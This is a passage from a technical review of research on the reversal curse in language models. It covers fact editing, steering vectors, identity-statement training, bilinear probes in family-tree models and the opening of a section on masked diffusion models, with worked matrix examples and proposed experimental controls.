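SAKE, a method by Scialanga, Laugel and colleagues (2025), in *SAKE*, edits facts at the final token. It starts with a set of prompts that an edit should affect, such as "The US president is" and "The son of the US president is". A language model or a human expert can write these prompts. SAKE records the last hidden state for each prompt, then records it again with added context that makes the unedited model give the new answer. From these it calculates a linear map,

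m(h) = Ah + b,

which gives the first set of states the same average and covariance as the second. When a new prompt is close enough to the original set, SAKE applies the map before the model chooses its next word.

A reverse query may be too far from the original prompts for SAKE to apply the map. If SAKE does apply it, the map pushes the model towards the answers in the training prompts. For the Eiffel Tower edit, those would mostly be "Rome", but the right answer to the reverse query is "Eiffel Tower". Adding reversed questions to the training prompts might fix this, but it would teach the reverse direction explicitly, as training on reversed text does.

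Other vectors at the final token encode a task rather than a particular fact. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) uses a "function vector" for translating English into Spanish. Researchers build one by comparing prompts containing correct word pairs with prompts containing shuffled pairs. They find the attention heads that best restore correct translation in the shuffled prompts and average those heads' outputs at the final token. A vector for the inverse relation could steer a model towards retrieving a subject, but the model would still need information identifying the right one.

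### Fine-tuning that acts like a constant vector

Some fine-tuning has nearly the same effect as adding one vector to the hidden states. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) studied LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small addition to its weight matrices. In one task, they trained Gemma 3 12B on distances and directions between real cities and a place called only by a label such as "City 12345". They then tested whether the model could identify the place and answer other questions about it.

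One experiment compared a layer's output with and without LoRA, at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In all three tasks shown, almost all the differences lay along a single direction. Adding a vector in this direction reproduced some of the fine-tuned behaviour, though less reliably than LoRA.

Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch. For the city task, they added the vector only at the codename. They suggest that it moves the codename's hidden state towards a concept the model already has, such as Tokyo, which would explain why the model can answer so many new questions about "City 12345". As with REMEDI, the vector would not be added anywhere in "Which codename stands for Tokyo?", because that question does not contain "City 12345".

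Adding a vector at every token can affect how a model answers a reverse query, but the effect may not be specific to that query. If the vector makes "Eiffel Tower" more likely after a question about Rome, it may do the same after a question about Pisa or London. This general preference would count as successful reversal on a benchmark with questions only about Rome.

A constant vector could also explain why Lampinen and colleagues' fine-tuned model prefers certain names. It is harder to see how a single vector could match 30 descriptions to 30 different names, as Berglund and colleagues' models learned to do in the forward direction. Wang, Engels and colleagues used tasks that each involved one concept or behaviour, so their explanation may not extend to fine-tuning on many separate facts.

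Another of their experiments shows that a constant vector can have different effects in different prompts. They trained a vector to make the model choose risky options only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Although they always added it at the final token, it worked on nearly 100% of new examples of the same kind. Their preliminary evidence suggests that the vector changes which earlier tokens the final token attends to.

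A vector could therefore in principle make the model answer "Eiffel Tower" only when the prompt mentions Rome. Training on forward queries wouldn't reward this, so it seems unlikely to happen by chance, but the method's design alone doesn't rule it out.

### A test of steered facts in reverse

No published experiment appears to have implanted facts by steering and then tested reverse queries. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), which uses steering for knowledge editing, takes four measures from RippleEdits but omits logical generalization, the one that includes reversals. The closest result is for GRACE, which replaces hidden states. It scored low on reverse QA in BAKE, but this is weak evidence about steering in general because its edits seldom carried over even to reworded forward questions.

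A country's capital would be a good relation to test, because the reverse query usually has one right answer and forward steering already works well. If a researcher steers a model to say that the capital of France is Madrid, the reverse query is "Madrid is the capital of" and the desired answer is "France".

The researcher would first adjust the strength of each vector until the forward answer was equally likely for all three injection sites. The forward answer needs checking for every fact, because a failed reverse query means little if the forward edit failed too. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that earlier work found standard steering vectors push behaviour the wrong way on 30–50% of inputs.

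On the reverse query, the researcher would add each vector as the method prescribes, then try the subject's vector at the object's token, "Madrid". If that made "France" more likely, the vector might contain an association that works in both directions. The researcher would also train a separate vector to produce "France" from "Madrid", to test whether steering at that token can give the right answer at all.

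Adding random vectors of the same length as the steering vectors would show how much of any change comes from disturbing the model. REMEDI's vectors for counterfactual edits are often larger than the hidden states they modify, and a disturbance that large could make the model less likely to answer "Spain" without linking Madrid to France. The KN results in BAKE probably reflect a similar effect.

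Finally, the researcher would ask unrelated questions, such as "Oslo is the capital of", and measure

gain(q) = log P(France | q, steered) − log P(France | q, unsteered).

The part of the gain specific to the implanted fact is the gain on the Madrid question minus the average gain on unrelated questions. For example, a vector added at every token might produce a gain of 2.0 on the Madrid question and an average of 1.8 on the unrelated ones. "France" would then be about 7.4 times as likely after "Madrid is the capital of", but a general preference for "France" would account for all but a factor of about 1.2. If a vector fitted only to forward queries gave a much larger specific gain, and random vectors did not, this would be good evidence that steering had made the fact usable in reverse.

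## Adding identity statements to the training data

Reverse training works because it gives the model each fact in the missing order. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma and colleagues instead train models on forward facts, such as "Alice's husband is Bob", together with identity statements that link each person only to themselves, such as "The name of Alice is Alice". The identity statements don't reveal who is married to whom, but with the right wording, they enabled a model to name the wife in about half of the reverse queries.

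Lin, Chen and Xu had already used such statements, which they called an identity bridge, to help models combine two separately learned facts (*Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge*, 2025).

### A transformer with one layer

Ma and colleagues first study a transformer with one attention layer and no feed-forward layer. Each person and relation is one token. A query has two tokens, such as "Alice" and "husband", and the model has to predict a third, "Bob". Each woman has exactly one husband.

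Ma and colleagues fix the attention weights so that both tokens count equally. Training then changes only the output-value matrix, W, which turns each input token into a score for every possible answer. Leaving out a constant factor, the model adds the scores from the two tokens:

score(answer) = W(answer, person) + W(answer, relation).

Each person has a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in one position and 0 in all the others. W therefore has a separate column for each person, and no two people are represented as similar before training. "Husband" also has a one-hot vector. "Wife" has the negative of that vector, so the model scores a wife query by subtracting the husband column. The identity relation, "name", has a vector of zeros and adds nothing.

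The minus sign encodes the knowledge that "husband" and "wife" are inverses. Ma and colleagues treat it as a stand-in for what a model learns in pretraining, and justify it by the same regularity in word vectors that inspired the editing method BIRD.

Many matrices would fit the training facts, so the result depends on which one training finds. In a real transformer, W is the product of two matrices, output and value, which are trained separately. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Generalization or Hallucination?* that, under certain conditions, training the pair yields, up to overall scale, the W with the smallest nuclear norm among those that score every correct training answer at least one point above all other answers. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, which measure how strongly it stretches vectors along its main directions. Minimizing it favours matrices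 that reuse a few patterns.

### What forward training leaves at zero

Suppose there are two couples, Alice and Bob, and Carol and Dan, and the training data contain only the two husband facts. The solution in Ma and colleagues' proof gives the following matrix, multiplied here by 12 to remove fractions. Each column is an input token, and each row is a possible answer.

| | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
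|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Carol** | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| **Bob** | 7 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **Dan** | −5 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

For the forward query "Alice, husband", the model adds the first and last columns. Bob scores 7 + 2 = 9, and everyone else scores −3. For the reverse query "Bob, wife", it subtracts the husband column from Bob's column. Alice scores 0 + 2 = 2, but so does Carol. The two men score −2.

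Ma and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that this tie occurs for any number of couples. Their proof is long, but a shorter argument shows why. Forward facts use women as inputs and men as answers, so they fill the lower-left block of the matrix. Bob and Dan never appear as inputs, so no training example depends on their columns. Replacing a column with zeros can never increase the nuclear norm, so the smallest solution has zeros in both columns. The scores for "Bob, wife" then come entirely from the relation, which gives every woman the same score.

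The model correctly prefers women to men as answers to a wife query, but it cannot reliably identify the right woman. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) reaches a compatible conclusion from controlled experiments, attributing reversal failures to word order rather than a failure to understand inverse relations.

### How the identity statements change the matrix

Now add the statement that each person's name is their own. Solving the same minimization problem for two couples gives this matrix, rounded to two decimals and without the factor of 12:

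| | Alice | Carol | Bob | Dan | husband |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Alice** | 1 | 0 | −0.14 | −0.58 | −1 |
| **Carol** | 0 | 1 | −0.58 | −0.14 | −1 |
| **Bob** | 0 | −1 | 0.86 | −0.14 | 1 |
| **Dan** | −1 | 0 | −0.14 | 0.86 | 1 |

The forward query still works, since Bob scores 1 and everyone else scores at most 0. For "Bob, wife", Alice now scores −0.14 + 1 = 0.86 and Carol −0.58 + 1 = 0.42. Bob scores −0.14 and Dan −1.14, so the model answers "Alice", although no training statement went from Bob to her.

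Alice's lead over Carol is only 0.44, but continued training keeps increasing the scale of W. Any steady lead therefore eventually gives Alice nearly all the probability, although increasing the scale would not break a tie.

The lead comes from the part of the matrix that distinguishes one couple from the other. In each of the four blocks linking people to people, this part is the diagonal entry minus the off-diagonal entry. In the lower-left block, for example, it is 0 − (−1) = 1. In the upper-right block, which holds the reverse direction, it is called g.

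With forward facts alone, the four results form a small matrix with rows (0, g) and (1, 0). With the identity statements, the rows are (1, g) and (1, 1). The nuclear norm of a 2 × 2 matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries plus twice the absolute value of its determinant, so the two norms are

forward facts only: √(1 + g² + 2|g|) = 1 + |g|

with identity statements: √(3 + g² + 2|1 − g|).

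The first is smallest when g = 0, because a reverse link would only increase it. The second falls from 2.24 at g = 0 to 2 at g = 1, where both rows are the same and a single pattern is enough. The forward fact links Alice to Bob, and the identity statements link each of them to themselves. Storing those three links with the smallest possible value partly fills in the fourth, from Bob to Alice.

In the full matrix, g stops at 0.44. A higher g would also raise Alice's score for the query "Bob, name", where Bob has to stay one point ahead, and compensating for that would make the rest of the matrix larger.

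Both halves of the identity data are necessary. Without "The name of Bob is Bob", Bob is never an input and Bob's column returns to zero. Without "The name of Alice is Alice", the small matrix has rows (0, g) and (1, 1), and its norm is again smallest at g = 0. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) reports a similar requirement for models trained to fill in hidden tokens. Those models could reverse a fact only if training explicitly required them to predict its source entity, which corresponds to Alice here.

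Ma and colleagues trained the one-layer model on ten couples to check the theory. With forward facts alone, the rank of the correct reverse answer stayed near its starting level. When they added identity statements, the model got all the reverse queries right, and the trained weights matched the predicted pattern.

### The earlier account of training dynamics

*Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, by Zhu, Huang and colleagues, gave an earlier, more pessimistic analysis. In their one-layer model, every ordered pair of tokens has its own weight. Training on "A → B" increases the weight from A to B but does not change the weight from B to A. The probability of the trained answer approaches 1, while the probability of the reverse answer never rises above 1/M, where M is the vocabulary size.

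The training data in this proof include other pairs in both orders, from which the model could learn that the two relations are inverses. These pairs don't help, because each example changes only the weights of its own tokens. Zhu and colleagues confirmed this with a 24-layer transformer based on GPT-2, which they trained on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 in one order. It learned the training statements almost perfectly but did no better than random guessing on the missing direction of the 60. Berglund and colleagues had seen the same failure when their training data included people whose facts appeared in both orders.

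Ma and colleagues' result is compatible with this one, although they present it as contrary. Both analyses predict failure when the model sees a pair in only one order and has no identity statements. They treat W differently. Zhu and colleagues merge the output and value matrices into one and train that directly, a common simplification in theoretical work. Huang and colleagues show that training a merged matrix minimizes the Frobenius norm instead, which is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. This norm depends only on the size of each entry, so repeated patterns don't reduce it. In the example with two couples, the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm therefore has g = 0 even with the identity statements.

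The merged and separate versions can represent the same functions, so they differ only in what they learn. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this on a related task with 80 subjects, each with a fact and an implication of that fact. The training data gave the fact for every subject but the implication for only a quarter of them. Both versions fitted the training data perfectly, but only the one with separate matrices predicted the missing implications.

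Separate matrices aren't sufficient, however. Ma and colleagues' own model had them and still failed on forward facts alone.

### Results on a pretrained model

For a more realistic test, Ma and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a Meta model with about a billion parameters. They randomly matched real first names into 100 husband-wife or parent-child pairs and ran each experiment with three random seeds.

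The statement "The name of Alice is Alice" didn't work, so the researchers reworded it as "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice". The training data for each couple then consisted of three questions. One asked for the name of Alice's husband and appeared six times, another asked for the wife of Alice's husband, and the third for the name of Bob. The test question, which asked for Bob's wife, was not in the training data.

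This wording follows from a proof that, in the one-layer model, reversal with identity statements is equivalent to out-of-context reasoning. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a model learns that several people live in Paris and speak French. When it is then trained only on the fact that Raul lives in Paris, it also answers that he speaks French. In the reworded data, "Alice's husband" has the name Bob and the wife Alice. "Bob" has the same name, so the model should infer that his wife is also Alice.

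| Training data | Names | Reverse accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Forward facts only | two tokens | about 0% |
| Forward facts and plain identity statements | two tokens | about 0% |
| Reworded statements | two tokens | about 50% |
| Reworded statements | three tokens | 10% |
| Reworded statements | numbers, one token | nearly 100% |

These results are for husbands and wives. The parent-child task also gave about 0% with forward facts alone and about 50% with the reworded statements. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure of 40%. Guessing among 100 wives would score 1%, so the effect is large with either figure.

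The result depends on the training settings. Accuracy ranged from 12% to 55% depending on the strength of weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training and also favours a small nuclear norm. Ma and colleagues searched for the best learning rate and weight decay but don't describe using a separate set of couples to choose them, so the best scores may be somewhat inflated. They also kept all the statements about each couple in the same training batch, which would rarely happen in ordinary pretraining.

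Many of the remaining errors come from copying. A model can correctly complete "The wife of Alice's husband is" by repeating the only name in the prompt, but copying also leads it to complete "The wife of Bob is" with "Bob". Within a few training steps, the models gave this wrong answer almost every time. The error rate fell to about 10% over the first 200 steps, then slowly rose again. With plain identity statements, the rate reached about 60%, and the models never learned to reverse the facts.

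The plain statements probably failed because a pretrained model can already copy a name from its prompt. It can complete "The name of Alice is" without changing anything it stores about Alice. The one-layer model can't copy, so it has to learn the answer through Alice's own column. Lin, Chen and Xu suggest that copying gives pretrained models a latent form of identity bridge. If so, that form isn't enough for reversal, since pretrained models still suffer from the reversal curse.

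### Whether the statements give away the answer

"The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" does not state the reversed fact, since someone who knew that Alice was married, but not to whom, could have written it. If Alice and Carol exchanged husbands, all the identity statements would stay the same, but the correct answers to the reverse queries would change. Unlike in reverse training, the model can therefore learn that Bob's wife is Alice, and not Carol, only from the forward facts.

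The statements give the model a lot of other help. They train it to answer a question about a wife with Alice's name, and do the same for every other woman in the test. Whoever prepares the data also has to know in advance which relation people will ask about in reverse.

Ma and colleagues don't test whether identity statements about some couples teach the model to reverse facts about others, which would be a more impressive result. Lin, Chen and Xu did a similar experiment on questions that combine two facts. They kept only some of the identity statements and hid or corrupted the rest. Accuracy closely followed the proportion they kept, which suggests that each statement helped mainly with its own item. Chaudhry and colleagues found the same limit when they added written inferences for only one of two sets of facts.

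The reworded statements also assume a one-to-one relation. "The wife of Alice's husband is Alice" is true if Alice's husband has only one wife, but "The book by the author of *The Trial* is *The Trial*" is not, because Kafka wrote other books.

The model also seems to draw links whether or not they are valid. Huang and colleagues fine-tuned five models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on invented associations, such as one between a person's sport and their favourite music. For new people, the models ranked the music that fit the association between 0.17 and 1.28 on average, where 0 is the top rank and guessing among the five kinds of music would give 2. The models did better with cities and languages, where the association was real, but they generalized in both cases. The answer "Alice" is thus an inference in the sense that it depends on the forward fact, but the same process can produce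 false conclusions when two things merely occur together in the data.

### From one layer to many

The near-perfect score on one-token names suggests that the theory is relevant to deep models, because those names match its assumption that each person is a single token. Other names may share the tokens of a longer name, so the model has no single column in which to store facts about that person. This may explain the drop to 10% for three-token names, although the theorem doesn't cover them.

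With a second relation, a one-layer model that adds two columns can't store some sets of facts even in the forward direction. Suppose Alice's husband is Bob and her boss is Dan, while Carol's husband is Dan and her boss is Bob. To get the husbands right, Alice's column has to favour Bob over Dan more strongly than Carol's column does, but to get the bosses right, it has to favour him less strongly, and no matrix can do both. Deep transformers can store these facts, so they must use the relation in a more complicated way than the theorem describes.

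Lin, Chen and Xu found that identity statements became less effective as the number of relations grew. They trained 12-layer models with designs similar to Llama, Qwen3 and Gemma to combine two facts. Accuracy on new combinations was nearly perfect with one relation in the first step, but it fell steadily as the number rose to nine. The one-layer model declined in a similar way to a standard GPT-2, which they take as evidence that both use a shortcut, linking the subject directly to the final answer instead of reasoning through the intermediate item.

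A deep model might also use the reworded statements in a way the one-layer model can't. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found strong evidence that when a model answered two-step questions, its hidden states contained the intermediate item by layer 5, before the final answer emerged. If Llama does the same with "The wife of Alice's husband is", its hidden state at "husband" already represents Bob, and training teaches the later layers to go from there to Alice. The model would then be trained on the reversed fact, with Bob's name supplied by the forward one.

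For this to help with the test question, the hidden state for "Alice's husband" has to resemble the one the model computes when it reads "Bob". Models don't learn this resemblance automatically. Lin, Chen and Xu took the state a model had computed for the intermediate item and inserted it where the item's name would normally appear. A model trained without identity statements completely failed to continue to the second fact. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) proves, for a simplified model, that identity statements align the two representations, which otherwise remain nearly unrelated. "The name of Bob is Bob" may align them in Llama.

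Ma and colleagues didn't examine Llama's hidden states, so it is unclear which route Llama takes. One could test this by replacing the hidden state at "husband" in Alice's question with the one from Carol's question. If Llama internally retrieves Bob before answering, it should then answer "Carol", but if it copies the name from the question, it should still answer "Alice".

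## Models trained from scratch on family trees

In Ma and colleagues' study, the identity statements named the same relation that the researchers later tested. Kim and colleagues instead gave their models only plain facts about invented families, and withheld the reverse facts for half of the families. Some of the models still inferred the missing facts. When the researchers edited a marriage in one of these models, the reversed fact changed too, which seldom happens when researchers edit the weights of pretrained models.

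### The families and the withheld facts

The data describe 1,000 families of ten people each, all with the same structure. Two couples each have a son and a daughter. One couple's son marries the other couple's daughter, and they also have a son and a daughter. Eight relations connect these people: husband, wife, father, mother, son, daughter, brother and sister. Everyone in a family shares a middle and a last name. Each fact is a bare sentence such as "Jacob Scott Wall son Dalton Scott Wall", which means Jacob's son is Dalton.

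A complete family has 36 facts. The training data include all of them for 500 families. For the other 500, the data omit the 12 facts about fathers and mothers, and these 6,000 facts make up the test. Given the prompt "Dalton Scott Wall father", the model should continue with Jacob. This is a reverse query because every training sentence about this parent and child puts Jacob first.

"Father" is not quite the inverse of "son", because mothers have sons too. Reversing "Jacob son Dalton" shows only that Jacob is one of Dalton's parents. To conclude that Jacob is the father, the model also needs a fact such as "Jamie Scott Wall husband Jacob Scott Wall". It can learn how these relations combine from the complete families.

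Each training document lists all the available facts about one family in random order. Each family has 1,000 such documents, and training makes 20 passes through them, so each fact appears 20,000 times during training.

### Strong weight decay and luck

Kim and colleagues trained 27 transformers on these data, each with 12 layers and about 206 million parameters. They tried nine strengths of weight decay, from 0 to 6, with three random seeds for each. At every training step, weight decay shrinks each weight by a fraction equal to the strength times the learning rate. At their highest learning rate, 0.0003, a strength of 1 shrinks each weight by 0.03% per step. As in Ma and colleagues' experiments, weight decay tends to favour solutions that reuse a few patterns for many facts.

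All 27 models learned the training facts perfectly. With a weight decay below 1, none of them could reliably supply the withheld facts. At higher settings, some models reached near-perfect accuracy on those facts, while others stayed low. Two models with the same setting could get very different results depending on the seed.

For closer study, the researchers picked models with more than 98% accuracy on the withheld facts and models with less than 40%. An accuracy of 40% may be little better than guessing. Each family has three fathers with two children each, so a model that had learned only which people are fathers, and named one of them at random, would be right a third of the time.

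### A score that works from both ends

To find out what distinguished the successful models, Kim and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of each person's name. They then fitted probes, which are simple formulas that try to predict from these hidden states who is related to whom. Their bilinear probe gives each relation r a matrix M and scores a pair of people as

score(s, r, o) = sᵀMo,

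where s and o are the two people's hidden states. The score should be 1 if the fact is true and 0 if it is false. Methods for completing databases of facts have used such matrices since at least 2011.

A small example shows how one matrix can serve both directions. Let Jamie's vector be (1, 0) and Jacob's (0, 1), and let M, the matrix for "husband", have the rows (0, 1) and (0, 0). For "Jamie husband Jacob", multiplying M by Jacob's vector gives (1, 0), and the product of that with Jamie's vector is 1. The transpose, Mᵀ, has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and serves as the matrix for "wife":

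| Statement | Matrix | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Jamie husband Jacob | M | 1 |
| Jacob husband Jamie | M | 0 |
| Jacob wife Jamie | Mᵀ | 1 |
| Jamie wife Jacob | Mᵀ | 0 |

The score is a single number, and transposing a single number doesn't change it, so sᵀMo = oᵀMᵀs for any matrix M and any vectors s and o. Mᵀ therefore gives "Jacob wife Jamie" the same score that M gives "Jamie husband Jacob".

Unlike a feed-forward layer, the bilinear score takes both people as inputs and measures how well they match, so answering a question means choosing the candidate with the highest score. Attention makes this type of comparison when it sets how much weight one token gives another. Kim and colleagues suspect that particular attention heads implement the relation matrices, but they haven't tested this.

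They compared the bilinear probe with two others. The linear probe is the formula that Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues used to approximate how a model gets from a subject to an object. The translational probe adds a fixed vector for each relation,

o ≈ s + v,

where v is the average difference between the hidden states of objects and subjects. BIRD's editing objective assumes a structure of this type. It can be reversed by subtracting v, but it has trouble when two people share an answer. Dalton and his sister Colleen have the same father, so adding the "father" vector to either of them should lead to Jacob, which is possible only if their own vectors are nearly identical.

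### What the probes found

Kim and colleagues fitted the probes on 125 complete families and tested them on 125 others. Each relation has three possible answers within a family, so a probe that used only the family and the relation, not the subject, would be right a third of the time.

In the models that could reverse facts, the accuracy of the bilinear probe rose sharply in layers 6 to 9 and peaked above 95%. The accuracy of the linear and translational probes stayed near or below one third. In the models that could not, all three probes did poorly on average.

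The results for single relations were less uniform. In the successful models, the translational probe worked only for "husband" and "wife". Some of the unsuccessful models had accurate linear maps for certain relations, so a model can have a one-way map without being able to reverse its facts.

The comparison favours the bilinear probe because it has far more numbers to fit. Its matrix has 896 × 896 entries, or about 800,000 for each relation, whereas the translational probe has only 896. A flexible probe can find patterns that the model never uses. But flexibility can't fully explain the bilinear probe's better result, because the same probe failed on the unsuccessful models and was tested on families that weren't used to fit it.

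It is harder to rule out that a model relies on all the families having the same shape. It could give each person a code for one of ten places in the tree, such as "mother in the youngest couple". A bilinear matrix could then pick out the right husband by matching family names and places. These codes would help the model infer missing facts, but they might not help much with families of other shapes.

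### Transposes and products

Kim and colleagues next tested whether the fitted matrices could be combined like the relations they represent. They used the transposed "husband" matrix to find wives and the transposed "wife" matrix to find husbands, and did the same with "brother" and "sister". This was highly accurate in the same middle layers of the successful models, but not in the unsuccessful ones.

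That sounds like direct evidence of two-way storage, but the way they fitted the matrices nearly guarantees it. For each relation, they chose the M that minimizes

½‖X − AMAᵀ‖² + ½λ‖M‖².

X is a table with a 1 for every true pair and a 0 for every other pair, each row of A is one person's hidden state, and λ limits the size of M. The table for "wife" is the table for "husband" with its rows and columns swapped, so if M is the best matrix for "husband", Mᵀ must be the best one for "wife" with the same λ. This holds for any hidden states, including those of a model that can't reverse anything. "Brother" and "sister" are also exact inverses in these data, because every pair of siblings is a boy and a girl. The transpose test should therefore give about the same result as fitting the inverse relation directly.

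The withheld facts require a different combination. Transposing "son" and "daughter" leads from a child to both parents, and following that with "husband" leaves only the father:

(M_sonᵀ + M_daughterᵀ) M_husband ≈ M_father.

Kim and colleagues don't report a test of this kind, which would have been closer to what the models had to do.

Their other test, composition, is more informative. A child's father is the husband of the child's mother, so the product M_mother M_husband should act like M_father. (They write the factors in the opposite order, as is usual for functions.) If the matrices are tables of zeros and ones, the product's entry for Dalton and Jacob counts the people who are both Dalton's mother and Jacob's wife. Only Jamie is both, so the entry is 1. With hidden states, the fitting procedure doesn't force the product of two matrices to resemble a third. All four compositions they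 tried worked well in the successful models, again mainly in layers 6 to 9.

### Changing a husband

In the editing experiment, Kim and colleagues made 50 separate edits to each model. Each edit changed a woman's husband to another member of the same family, using one of the complete families. Suppose that Katrina is married to Kyle, that their children are Zachary and Sandy, and that the edit makes Justin her husband. The test then covers these questions:

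| Question | Answer wanted | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Katrina's husband | Justin | the edit itself |
| Justin's wife | Katrina | the reversed fact |
| Zachary's and Sandy's father | Justin | the children's facts |
| Justin's son and daughter | Zachary and Sandy | the new father's facts |

They made each edit by fine-tuning on the one new sentence until the model had learned it. They updated only the second matrix of a single feed-forward layer, the same matrix that ROME edits, and repeated this for each of the 12 layers.

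Both kinds of model learned the new husband almost perfectly. The edit also changed most of the related answers in the models that could already infer withheld facts, but almost never did so in the others. Those that could infer withheld facts also preserved unrelated facts better. The editing method was the same throughout, so the difference must come from the models.

Some of the related questions test reversal better than others. If the edit made "Justin" a more likely answer to any question about this family, the model would get the children's father right without using the marriage. Checking the family's other facts partly guards against this. The question about Justin's wife is a cleaner test, because the answer is the subject of the edited sentence. It is also hard in this example, because Justin already has a wife, Veronica, whose name competes with Katrina's as London competed with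 Paris.

The changes to the children's facts also depend on a rule the model learned from the synthetic data, where a mother's husband is always her children's father. That rule would often be wrong in real families, because a woman's new husband doesn't become the father of her existing children.

### Why an early edit might reach the reversed fact

Edits carried over best when Kim and colleagues made them in layers 1 to 4, before the layers where the bilinear structure was clearest. They suggest that an edit has to be made while the model is still forming its representation of a person, so that later layers build the rest from the changed version. Hase and colleagues found a similar mismatch in GPT-J, where the layers that seemed to hold a fact did not indicate which layers were best to edit.

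The two-dimensional Eiffel Tower example left out processing by later layers. Also, all relatives in the family data share the last two parts of their names, so a question about Justin may trigger an edit to Katrina's facts much more strongly than a question about Rome triggers an edit to facts about the Eiffel Tower.

Chang, Mucsányi and Oh (2026), in *Dynamics Reveals Structure*, give a general condition for an update to reach a reversed fact. A small change to a model's weights, Δθ, changes the score of a fact q by approximately

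φ(q) · Δθ,

where φ(q) is the gradient, the list of how sensitive the score is to each weight. If every possible small change is to affect a fact and its reverse equally, the two gradients have to be identical. A model that calculated its "husband" and "wife" scores from one matrix and its transpose would meet this condition, because the two scores would be the same number.

They prove that the gradients must then consist of two kinds of component. One kind stays the same when the two people trade places. The other changes sign, and replacing the relation with its inverse changes the sign back. The 2 × 2 matrix for "husband" can be split up in this way:

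M = S + K, where S has rows (0, ½) and (½, 0), and K has rows (0, ½) and (−½, 0).

S gives Jamie and Jacob a score of ½ in either order. K adds ½ for "Jamie husband Jacob" and subtracts ½ for "Jacob husband Jamie", so the first totals 1 and the second totals 0. Transposing M leaves S unchanged and reverses the sign of K, so "Jacob wife Jamie" also scores 1.

Chang and colleagues think practical language models probably lack this structure. Their evidence comes from negation. The gradients of a fact and its denial should point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1, but in three models from the Qwen3 and Olmo3 families it was about 0.85. They don't report the same measurement for reversed facts. Their condition is also stricter than necessary for a single edit, because it requires every possible small update to carry over, and an editor needs only one that does.

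### What the correlation can support

Kim and colleagues compared each model's highest bilinear probe accuracy in any layer with its best carry-over from an edit in any layer. The two were closely related, with an R² of 0.939 (1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship). They conclude that bilinear structure is a key to consistent editing.

An R² this high is less impressive when the models fall into two groups. For example, two equally large groups might be 60 percentage points apart on both measures, with the measures varying independently within each group with a standard deviation of 6 points. R² would still be about 0.92, although probe accuracy would not predict which models within a group edit best. Any other property that separates the groups, including accuracy on the withheld facts, would correlate similarly with carry-over.

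Models with the same weight decay but different random seeds sometimes turned out differently, so comparing only those models would at least rule out weight decay as the direct cause. A stronger test would disrupt the structure itself by disabling the attention heads that best match the fitted matrices in a successful model, then checking whether edits stop carrying over while the model can still recall facts normally.

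### Other data and pretrained models

No one seems to have published a direct replication of the editing result yet. The closest independent study, *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, also trained transformers from scratch on invented families but reached a different conclusion about word order. After training on "A is the father of B", its models could answer "Who is the son of A?" more than 95% of the time under good conditions, even though the training data never stated that inverse fact. But this question names A and the answer is B, the same order as in the training sentence. Accuracy was far lower when the order was reversed.

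The two studies may be compatible. The second used a weight decay of 0.1, a setting at which all of Kim and colleagues' models also failed. It also chose each person's names independently, so relatives had no shared surname to connect them. In Kim and colleagues' data, "Jamie Scott Wall husband" trains the model to produce "Jacob" after the family name, which it can also use when asked for Dalton's father. Training on the second study's data with strong weight decay would help to separate these explanations, but nobody has reported doing so.

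The family documents also give much more practice in reversal than Berglund and colleagues' data did, because in the complete families a fact and its reverse occur in the same document, in either order. The model therefore often has to predict one after seeing the other.

More data may not help a model of fixed size. In *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, accuracy on the unstated inverse facts fell below 5% when the number of training families reached 200,000, probably because the model had too many names to memorize. Deeper models did substantially better. As the number of families grew, models became better at applying inverse relations to new people described in the prompt, so they had learned the rule but couldn't apply it to facts they hadn't memorized.

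Training from scratch can also produce structured representations that are not bilinear. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied small transformers in which each subject's vector is roughly a sum of its answers, one for each relation. The feed-forward layer only selects the answer that fits the question. When they froze that layer and gave the subjects suitable new vectors, the layer worked for entirely new facts. Such a representation need not be reversible, because Jamie's vector could contain Jacob as the answer to "husband" without Jacob's vector containing Jamie.

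Kim and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unknown whether large pretrained models have a bilinear structure for facts, and they consider it unlikely that such models encode all knowledge in one form. The closest test so far concerns relations between words. Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, fitted a bilinear probe to hidden states from three pretrained models, including Llama-3.1-8B. The probe had to classify "bird" as the broader term for "robin", for example, and then give the inverse relation when the two words were swapped.

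Cao and colleagues scored how often their probe got both orders right and subtracted the score of a probe fitted to random vectors. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best result was 0.18, for Llama on broader terms. For parts and wholes, no model scored above 0.07. The scores are low partly because the probe had trouble recognizing the relations even in one order. Cao and colleagues also excluded names and took their main results from the last layer, whereas the structure in the family models was clearest in the middle layers. A comparable test on pretrained models would use one-to-one facts about people or places, probe every layer, and then edit the same facts to see whether edits to the better-encoded ones also work in reverse.

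## Editing masked diffusion models from both sides

Kim and colleagues' family models learned to infer withheld facts despite having a causal mask, which masked diffusion models lack. Developers train a masked diffusion model by hiding a random share of the tokens in each text, and the model learns to fill the gaps from the visible tokens on both sides. To answer a prompt, it starts with a row of gaps and fills them over several steps.

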